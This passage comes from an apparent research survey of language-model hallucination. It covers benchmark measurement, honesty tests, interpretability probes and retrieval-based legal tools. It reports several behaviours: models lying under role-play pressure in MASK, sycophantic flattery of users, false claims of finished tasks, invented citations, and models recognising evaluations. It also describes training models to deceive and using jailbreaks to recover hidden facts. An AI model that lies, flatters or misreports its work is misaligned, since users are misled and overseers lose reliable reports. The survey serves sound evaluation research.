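A model's hallucination rate also depends on its instructions. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, and applying the AA-Omniscience formula to their figures gives a hallucination rate of 25% on the ordinary test and 98% on the same questions when they told the model in the prompt that only right answers earn credit. A developer could therefore lower the rate for a particular benchmark by adding a sentence to the prompt.

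Different organizations also use the same name for different measures, so comparing hallucination rates from two sources is of little use to a buyer who doesn't check the definitions. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m., gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A copy from 5:20 p.m. gave 2%, and the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users can get. Two months later, Artificial Analysis gave the closely related GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%. A change in the model can hardly explain a gap that large, but a different choice of questions and denominator easily could. For example, Opus 5.5's 17 errors per 100 questions are 17% of all questions but 50% of failures, and both figures would presumably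 be much lower on ordinary questions.

A developer could inflate a model's benchmark score by training it on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, which suggests little such inflation. The firm has also begun to penalize errors outside trivia. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, which covers 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

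### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that a model could have learned. People also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded, because they rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. For example, "A train leaves at noon and travels 300 kilometres. When does it arrive?" leaves out the train's speed. To respond well, a model has to detect the fault in the question, which is a different skill from detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

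Models' difficulty with unanswerable questions predates chatbots. When SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test, added such questions to an existing set, a strong system of the time scored 20 points lower. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. They concluded that abstention was an unsolved problem and that larger models were hardly better at it. Training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on.

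The incentives described by Kalai and colleagues may explain this. Reasoning training usually consists of problems that have solutions, so it rarely if ever rewards a model for replying that a problem can't be solved. Yona and colleagues similarly suggest that long reasoning favours finishing a line of argument over stopping, and they cite other work in which reasoning increased hallucination. But they also cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. Reasoning may therefore improve a model's information about its own uncertainty while training discourages the model from acting on that information.

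Longer reasoning does not always make a model less likely to decline to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had its 4% hallucination rate at a high effort setting. That result comes from questions that have answers, though, and a model that admits to gaps in its memory may still calculate an arrival time for the train when the question has no answer.

### Lying under pressure

Unlike these tests, MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, shows which wrong answers are lies. It compares what a model says under pressure with what it believes. To apply pressure, the prompt might cast the model as a press officer for a company that has recalled a product, then have a journalist ask whether there was a recall. To find out what the model believes, the tester drops the role and asks the same question in several neutral ways.

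Many leading models lied readily under this kind of pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This is the clearest benchmark evidence against the idea that models become more honest as they gain knowledge.

MASK counts the share of cases in which a model lies, so a model that replies "I can't comment on that" scores as well as one that tells the journalist the truth. A developer could raise the score by training a model to evade questions, and the journalist would be no better informed. MASK also leaves out guesses. If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks for a stranger's birthday, it has no belief for its statement to contradict, so MASK can't record a lie. AA-Omniscience and MASK therefore largely measure different events, and a good result on one is weak evidence about performance on the other.

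It is also somewhat unclear whose dishonesty MASK detects, because the pressure to lie usually comes from instructions. A model playing a press officer may be doing what it was told in a role that everyone understands. This objection has some force when the journalist knows that press officers are partisan. It has less when the listener believes the statement, since an instruction to deceive a customer does not make the deception honest. In either case, MASK tests whether a model will lie when someone gives it a motive. An AI programmer that writes a reassuring summary overnight has no such instruction, and its motive, if it has one, comes from training.

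### Which known faults have disappeared

If training mainly removes errors that somebody catches, faults that are easy to check should disappear first. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, provide the best data so far on which faults have disappeared. They retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in the effect by model release date, and they called the finding expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026. By that standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

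Inventing references is one of the faults that have mostly disappeared. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely make up a reference, although some other models still do. Models also rarely miscount letters or fail at arithmetic in unusual number bases now. One of the three faults that grew is a kind of flattery in which a model's praise for something depends on whether the user has said they like it.

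Flattery as a whole did not grow. Six of the eleven findings about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when users challenge them. That tendency faded while praise for users' work grew, as the checking explanation predicts. Both faults involve giving way to the user, but graders can use an answer key to detect an abandoned correct answer, and they have no such key for the quality of a user's poem.

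Other results in the study don't fit this explanation well. Models still invent names of software packages, though less often, even though anyone can look up whether a package exists. The three faults that grew were flattery, the tendency of models acting as judges to prefer their own writing, and the failure to produce evenly distributed random numbers, even though a short script can detect the last of these.

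A narrower version of the explanation fits the findings better, because all three faults that grew are invisible in a single reply. Any one random number looks acceptable, one favourable verdict may be deserved, and praise appears slanted only when a tester states the opposite preference and the praise reverses. Checkers in reinforcement learning normally score replies one at a time, so they would tend to miss such patterns even when a researcher could find them quickly. There are exceptions even to this version. Models used to decline more often in Arabic than in English and to prefer abstracts written by AI. Both are patterns across many replies, yet neither finding still holds.

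Several other explanations could produce much the same results:

- Models may have become more capable in general. A model that has absorbed more of the scientific literature needs to invent fewer titles, whether or not anyone penalized the inventions.
- Widely cited faults attract repairs. The number of times "r" occurs in "strawberry" became a public joke, and developers could have trained on that question or on the published prompts, which Queen and Zou reused.
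- Striking results from one model tend to shrink when others repeat them on new models. This could account for some of the weakened findings, though hardly for a fall from 55% to almost nothing.
- Users like flattery, so developers may have been rewarding it all along.

The last of these has independent support. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. When a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time. When one user asked whether it was acceptable to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up. In experiments with 2,405 participants, people preferred the flattering models, even though a single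 flattering exchange made them less willing to apologize or repair a conflict.

Training on user ratings can teach a model to cater to this preference. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. The company admitted relying too heavily on users' immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian report on the Stanford study. Demand and checking are hard to separate here, because a user who rates a reply is also checking it. A flattering reply that earns a thumbs-up resembles a bluff, except that the user may not want to see through it.

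The study is therefore consistent with easily checked faults disappearing first, but it doesn't establish this, because Queen and Zou grouped their findings by topic rather than by how easy each fault is to detect. A fairer test would have people rate all 50 faults for ease of checking without knowing the results, then compare the ratings with which faults disappeared. Only three faults grew, so even that test would provide weak evidence about growing faults, which matter most.

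Better models have also not yet eliminated fake references from scientific papers. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* reports that an American and Finnish team examined the references in half a million papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and found more than 1,100 that were probably fake, with the proportion rising over the period. In UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University attributes the rise to wider use of language models, including older ones. The number of errors in print can rise even as the error rate per reply falls, if many more people use the models.

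### How a test can manufacture false claims

All these results depend on the benchmark measuring something about the model. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, tested that assumption by keeping the model fixed and changing the test. The model, GLM-5.2, plays a text adventure in which it must find a certain place and a token that belongs there before it runs out of moves. It can stop early and declare the outcome. The game's software tracks where everything is, so no person or model has to judge whether a declaration is true. The game ends in a win as soon as the player finds the target and registers it, so any player who stops and declares the quest complete is wrong.

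In the first series the player could declare the quest either complete or unreachable. In the second, it could also declare it incomplete. Bronder ran four identical games ten times under each rule:

| Outcome of 40 runs | Two verdicts allowed | Three verdicts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (always false) | 22 | 7 |
| Unreachable | 16 | 0 |
| Incomplete | not available | 28 |
| Budget ran out | 2 | 5 |

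In the first column, GLM-5.2 falsely claimed success more than half the time. Most of those claims disappeared once the player could say that it hadn't finished. The two series ran at different times, so a change in the hosted model could have contributed, but removing the forced choice seems the most likely cause of the drop. "Incomplete" can never be proved wrong in this game, though, so a player might choose it because it is safe and not because it fits the evidence. The test would then make the player look more honest than it is.

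Telling the model how to win had an even larger effect. Bronder added one sentence explaining that only registering the target together with its token completes the quest, and that stopping to declare success completes nothing. False verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58, so some of what looked like lying was evidently confusion about what "complete" meant. The model also tried to register a target in 42 games, up from 4, and stopped to give a verdict in only 10, down from 43. It therefore had fewer chances to make a false claim. The evidence that it became more careful when it did have the chance is weaker, because ten verdicts with no false ones are still compatible with an underlying rate of about one false verdict in four.

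On three of the four games, ten repetitions under identical conditions produced differing outcomes, so running each game only once would have made chance results look like consistent behavior. A few outcomes were also recorded wrongly. The player once wrote "But I do not halt yet", and a second model, which translated its prose into moves, logged this as a declaration that the quest was complete, with 75% confidence. In a later series, 11 of 256 recorded endings were doubtful in this way, and 10 of those 11 were counted as false or unproven claims of completion.

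Bronder studied one player model in one invented world and does not expect effects of the same size in other tests. The general warning still applies elsewhere, since a single added instruction also caused the swing in GPT-5-mini's answers on SimpleQA. It matters most for agents, whose reports of finished work depend on what they took "finished" to mean. A benchmark that gives an agent no way to report partial success will record many false reports of success.

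Better design can remove these artefacts, but two limits would remain. Bronder cites evidence that models can tell at better than chance rates when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well on a benchmark may not do so in ordinary use. And even a game that records every fact about its world does not record what the player believed. Many of the false claims of completion came after the player reached a place that a character had wrongly named as the target. The player may have trusted the character, guessed, or stopped without caring whether the claim was true, and the transcript would look much the same in each case.

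## Studies of whether models can tell guesses from knowledge

Researchers need evidence from inside the model to tell whether a false statement was a guess, a lie or a sincere mistake. A model can report a doubt only if the doubt leaves some internal trace, which limits how much honesty anyone can ask of it. Researchers look for that trace by asking the model for a probability, comparing its answers to a repeated question, and reading its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

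### Asking for a probability

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used two probabilities that are still in use. P(True) is the probability a model gives to one of its own answers being correct. A researcher shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads off the probability that the next word is "True". P(IK), short for "I know", applies to a question rather than to a particular answer. It usually comes from a small classifier added on top of the model, and it should match the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. If a model answers a question 30 times and gets 12 right, P(IK) should be 0.4.

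P(True) takes little compute, but it relies on the model's self-evaluation, which later training can distort. A method that doesn't use self-evaluation avoids part of this problem.

### Comparing repeated answers

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) have the model answer the same question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. In their example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even with identical instructions.

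Differences in wording have to be removed first, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. A language model or similar program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version of the method, if $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, ten that split seven to three between two meanings score 0.61, and ten with ten different meanings score 2.30. For longer texts, such as biographies, the method breaks the text into single claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and checks whether the model answers them consistently.

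Farquhar and colleagues tested how well several signals predicted errors across 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored each signal by AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, P(True) 0.698, and entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning 0.691. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations, averaged 0.687 and did worse on questions unlike its training questions.

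The method can raise false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the grouping step counted these as different answers. More seriously, the method can't detect errors the model repeats. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may give it ten times out of ten and score zero, the same score it would get for repeating a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, a narrower use of the word than usual. They argue that such errors are common, since their method detects no other kind yet outperformed a probe that could in principle do so. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the proportions of different kinds of error may have changed.

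### Reading the activations

Some hallucinations about people and things seem to start with a familiar name. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but familiar names activate features (patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept) that switch this default off. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, the default can still switch off, and the model makes something up.

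*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* looked for such a feature in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe scored 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the strength of the feature did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse. A researcher may be able to read information from a feature without being able to fix the model's behaviour by adjusting that feature.

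In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models answer questions even when their activations carry signs that they shouldn't. They gave answerable and unanswerable questions to ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention. The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The difference between the scores also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.811. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the score for answering was at least as high as the score for abstaining.

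Each component of a model adds its output to a running total, so Nguyen and colleagues could work out how much each one contributed to that difference. They attached an adjustable gate to every component and trained the gates to favour answering when an answer existed and abstaining when it didn't. In separate runs, they added pressure to keep all gates open or to close them. They classed components whose gates shut despite the first pressure as promoting abstention, and those whose gates stayed open despite the second as promoting an answer. Typically about 5% of components met either test. The ones promoting an answer tended to act in earlier layers, while the ones promoting abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

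Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models became more cautious but no better at judging when to abstain. A small classifier that used the components' separate contributions reduced needless abstentions to 12.7% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points to 81.4%. The models' activations therefore contained useful information about when to abstain that the models did not fully use.

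The idea that some components promote answering and later ones suppress it is probably too simple. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering also made the models answer more often, because it damaged their ability to distinguish the two kinds of question. A classifier that read full activations did nearly as well as the one based on the circuit, with an average AUROC of about 0.84 against 0.86, so much of the useful information may not be specific to these components.

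The study also leaves out wrong answers to questions that have answers. A model may be able to recognize a question about an unknowable future from its wording, but a question about a stranger's birthday is worded just like one about a celebrity's. There is less evidence on the mechanism behind ordinary factual errors. *Ghost Tracks* offers preliminary evidence that one feature tends to dominate when a model's output is factual, while several competing features remain active when it hallucinates.

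### What it costs to withhold doubtful answers

A model's uncertainty signal helps remove errors only if it is much stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on biographies.

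Their simulation, in which cutting errors from 25% to 5% cost 52% of the right answers, used a signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Right answers tended to have high confidence and wrong ones low confidence, with an overlap modelled on published data. The simulated model withheld its least confident answers until it was giving wrong answers to only 5% of all questions. Yona and colleagues also give the losses for better signals, which translate into these results per 100 questions:

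| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| AUROC 0.71 (52% of right answers lost) | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| AUROC 0.85 (about 28% lost) | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| AUROC 0.95 (under 5% lost) | over 71 | 5 | under 24 |

Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches 0.95 on questions demanding this kind of knowledge.

After the model with an AUROC of 0.71 withholds 59 answers, 5 of the 41 it still gives are wrong, or about 12%. To bring that share down to at most 5%, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers under the simulation's distributions. The 97% figure is only a rough guide, because it depends heavily on the shape of the distributions at very high confidence.

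Better calibration would not reduce these losses, since the simulated scores were already almost perfectly calibrated. Among 100 answers with 60% confidence, calibration doesn't show which 40 are wrong. The model can either give all 100, including the 40 errors, or withhold all 100 and lose 60 correct answers.

In the earlier SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini gave about 73% fewer wrong answers and about 27% fewer right ones when nobody mentioned scoring than when it was told to guess. For the same cut in errors, the simulated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 would lose about 44% of right answers, so the real model did noticeably better than the simulated one. Much of the evidence behind the 0.70 to 0.85 range comes from models as old as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4. Gemini 4's low error rates suggest that newer models may have improved, although a model's AUROC can't be determined from its accuracy and hallucination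 rates alone.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that the gap is fundamental. Other researchers think models represent which statements are true, and that better probes will find this representation. Yona and colleagues reply that it would have to cover the whole range of rare facts. They point out that existing truth probes transfer poorly to new kinds of question, and that training models to confess misconduct has not carried over to hallucinations. This evidence makes a universal truth signal look unlikely, but failed searches can't rule one out.

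### Stating the doubt

Yona and colleagues propose that models keep giving answers they are unsure of but say how unsure they are. They call this aim faithful uncertainty, meaning that the confidence a model states in each answer should match its intrinsic confidence in that answer. In the group of 100 answers above, the user would receive all 60 right answers and all 40 errors, each marked as doubtful.

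They measure intrinsic confidence by consistency. If four out of ten repeated answers contradict the one the model gave, its intrinsic confidence in that answer is 0.6. They measure stated confidence as the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, which another model estimates. Faithfulness is then

$$1 - \text{average over claims of } |\text{stated confidence} - \text{intrinsic confidence}|$$

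If the wording suggests 95% confidence and the intrinsic confidence is 60%, the score is 0.65. A model that states every claim with complete certainty scores 0.5 when its score is averaged evenly over all levels of intrinsic confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording is a poor guide to how consistent their answers are.

This goal should be easier to reach than eliminating errors, because the model only has to detect its own inconsistency and choose suitable words, which doesn't require access to the outside world. Yona and colleagues compare the model to a doctor who doesn't know everything but whom patients trust to distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. They also expect the confidence signal to help a model decide when to search for information and which results to trust. They respond to the objection that users prefer decisive answers by arguing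 that a model can flag one date or one line of code as uncertain without hedging the whole response.

Measuring belief by consistency has a weakness, because training can make a model repeat a guess. Yona and colleagues note that later training tends to concentrate a model's output on fewer answers and make it more overconfident. If training led a model to answer "September 10" every time someone asked for a particular stranger's birthday, its measured intrinsic confidence would rise to 1, and stating the date without a hedge would count as perfectly faithful, although the model would have no more information than before. A developer could therefore improve the score by making guesses more repeatable. Comparing the consistency measure with P(True) or a probe would help reveal this, since they may fail in different ways.

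### Guess, lie or mistake

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a model knows it is guessing when it hallucinates. A student who has no idea who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona could write "John Smith" on a test and have perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of a point, but most students would be too embarrassed. Alexander argues that models have no such shame and that training rewards lucky guesses. He originally titled the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends persuaded him to drop that title, since the model is giving its best guess and has no better answer to hide.

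The essay states that features related to deception become active when a model hallucinates, and offers this as evidence that models know what they are doing. Alexander had made a similar claim in *The Road To Honest AI*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, writing that a model's internal honesty pattern weakens "whenever" it hallucinates. That post draws on *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many academic co-authors, so the paper is probably the source of the essay's claim too.

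In one study, researchers instructed a model to be honest or dishonest about a set of facts, found a direction in its activations that distinguished the two conditions, and used it as a lie detector. The detector was right more than 90% of the time on new examples of the same kind. The researchers write only that they have "observed" that it can identify hallucinations, and they leave a comprehensive evaluation to future research. They don't establish that it responds to every hallucination, or how often it responds to sincere statements.

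The researchers' own examples suggest that it responds to more than lying. It reacted when the model discussed the consequences of a lie, including in the phrase "say that I did better". It also gave a slight signal when the model truthfully reported a grade of D-minus. At that point the model gave D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. The researchers see this as potential for dishonesty, but it could equally reflect uncertainty between the two letters. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised the same doubt about Alexander's claim, asking whether the features encode deception or merely uncertainty.

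Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined cases where a probe classified a statement correctly but the model's own output was wrong. Some researchers had taken such cases as a sign that the model was lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues found that in many cases the probe did better simply because it was better calibrated on questions where the model was unsure.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared deception with hallucination in *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs*. They took questions about cities, films, players and songs that a model answered correctly, then trained the model to give false or evasive answers to some of them. To check that it still had the facts, they used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around trained restrictions) and recovered the right answer in about 75% of cases. They kept only those cases as examples of deception, and used questions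 that the original model had answered wrongly as examples of hallucination.

A classifier distinguished deception from hallucination with 81% accuracy using the model's activations. Adjusting the activations switched the model between deceptive and correct answers in roughly 30% to 50% of cases, but had no comparable effect on hallucinations. One would expect this difference if the model had a correct answer to recover only when it was deceiving. The result counts against the idea that hallucinations are generally lies.

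The experiment can't settle the question for ordinary lies, because Lu and colleagues created their examples by training a model to fail on particular questions. A model that lies to achieve a goal might differ internally. Smith and Chughtai argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers still lack the examples they need to test such detectors, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Lu and colleagues' classifier also mistook 44.5% of correct answers for deception, which suggests that it mainly detected whether the model knew the fact and was much worse at detecting whether the model was concealing it.

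The "lie" description is therefore poorly supported, but "shameless guess" fits many errors well. When a model gives a different answer on each attempt, its own output distribution contains evidence that any one answer is unreliable. A commenter, apparently Alexander, argues that answering and guessing differ only in how probable the speaker thinks the statement is and in the social rules for phrasing it. On that view, the fault is stating a guess as though it were knowledge, which is close to what Yona and colleagues say.

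They disagree about whether the model knows. A model can have evidence that an answer has a 60% chance of being right without any evidence that this particular answer is wrong. Yona and colleagues also cite studies of errors that models make with high intrinsic confidence. Alexander's account doesn't fit these errors, since nothing inside the model marks them as guesses.

A model that consistently repeats an error may still have information that favours the right answer, so consistency alone can't establish that the error is sincere. *Representation Engineering* also tested models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. When the researchers adjusted a 13-billion-parameter model's activations toward honesty, its accuracy rose from 35.9% to as much as 54.0%. The adjustment supplied no new facts, so the model presumably already had information that favoured some of the right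 answers.

### Which errors an honest model could disclose

When a model guesses a stranger's birthday, its answers vary, and several methods can detect this variation, so an honest model could disclose that it is guessing. It could also often report that a question lacks the information needed for an answer, since Nguyen and colleagues found usable signs of the missing information even in models that answered anyway. If it had 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, it could warn that about 40 will be wrong but could not identify the wrong ones.

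A model can also disclose deliberate falsehoods, because it has the information needed to correct them. An AI programmer whose tests failed, for example, needs no new information to report the failure. But a model could not disclose a sincere mistake, such as a false claim learned from its training text, if it has no information against it. Better facts or an outside check could correct such an error, but training the model to be candid could not.

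## Tests of retrieval and citation

Retrieval is meant to supply facts that a model lacks by finding documents for it to answer from. Companies have advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination, especially to lawyers.

### From question to citation

If someone asks a model without retrieval when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, it has to answer from memory. That works for a famous case but not for an obscure one. A system with retrieval looks up the case and puts the record in front of the model. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools that work this way, and their examples show how each step can fail:

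1. The system turns the question into a search query. Given a bar exam question about an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence.
2. A search engine compares the query with a large collection of documents, by keywords or by similarity of meaning. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.
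3. The system selects some passages and adds them to the model's prompt. A passage can be on topic but out of date. Lexis+ AI took its test for abortion laws from one court's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled.
4. The model writes an answer from the question and the passages, and may misread them. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The passage was describing an announcement by the company that made the game.
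5. The system attaches citations, either while the model writes or afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool adds them afterwards and leaves out overruled cases. One of its answers included a rule from an overruled Missouri decision without citing anything, so the reader had no link to follow for the claim most likely to be false.

The tools failed at different steps. Poor search results contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and reasoning errors contributed to 28%. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%, so better search would probably have helped it less.

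Searching the open web adds the problem of conflicting sources. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Models such as GPT-4.1 got almost none of the hardest questions right, though the researchers chose those questions because such models failed them.

### Invented sources and unsupported claims

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much web search helps in longer conversations. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. In each conversation, a second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. They prompted the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims.

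An automated judge then picked out individual claims, searched for the cited sources and read their full text where necessary. It checked separately whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, so a true claim with the wrong citation also counted. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented packages and functions, and graded whole responses.

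| Hallucination rate without search → with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate. One result for each model was worse with search, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

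On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's reference errors from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. The reference error rate fell more in relative terms (82% against 65%), while the rate of unsupported content fell by more percentage points (54.4 against 31.6).

Neither comparison is quite fair, because a claim with an invented source almost always fails the content check as well. Removing one fake reference can therefore lower both figures. Subtracting the reference errors from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them:

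| Share of claims on research questions, without search → with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Source invented or misidentified | 38.6% → 7.0% | 28.1% → 6.4% |
| Source real, claim unsupported | 45.4% → 22.6% | 47.2% → 46.2% |
| Source real, claim supported | 16.0% → 70.4% | 24.7% → 47.4% |

Search removed most of the invented sources for both models. Its effect on a less visible problem, unsupported claims with real sources, depended heavily on the model. It halved these claims for Opus 4.5 but left them almost unchanged for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Even so, the unsupported share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with real sources fell from 66% to 49%.

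This pattern can arise without any incentive to deceive. A search engine returns real titles and links, so a model can get a reference right by copying it, but it has to read the source to get the content right. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedias, which may explain much of the difference between them.

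Unsupported content also takes much more work to detect. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten responses. The automated judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content, so the content figures are less certain.

The two models date from late 2025, so 30% is probably too high for the best current systems. Queen and Zou found that some newer models rarely invent references, which is encouraging, but search had already mostly removed that fault. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which citation hallucinations did not consistently decline, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

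### Commercial legal research tools

In 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not choose them based on the results. The questions included general research questions, questions about particular jurisdictions or recent changes, simple facts about cases, and questions with a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

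Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because it gave so few full answers. It was accurate on 19%, and on 62% it either gave no useful answer or cited nothing for its claims. Nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinations.

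GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of legal research queries, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Magesh and colleagues, who ran the test, had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its rate and made retrieval look somewhat better by comparison.

These results contradict the "nearly zero" claim, at least for difficult questions. The LexisNexis claim holds only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard. But they deliberately chose hard questions, so their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter errors in ordinary work.

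Retrieval has a mixed record in later tests. LLRX describes a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 research questions to three specialist legal products and to ChatGPT with web search. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the specialist products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. On an overall score that also covered source quality and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. But Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025)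 reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the industry's products perform.

Westlaw and Lexis did much worse in a test of newer features that survey the law of all 50 states. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables compiled by US Department of Labor lawyers. Westlaw AI was right on 58% and Lexis+ AI on 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions in the tables. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, scored 83%.

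These results don't establish a trend, because each test set a different task. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same criticism of legal AI research generally, and adds that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* reports that Google and Anthropic have begun offering lawyers products that also draw on outside databases.

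### What retrieval adds

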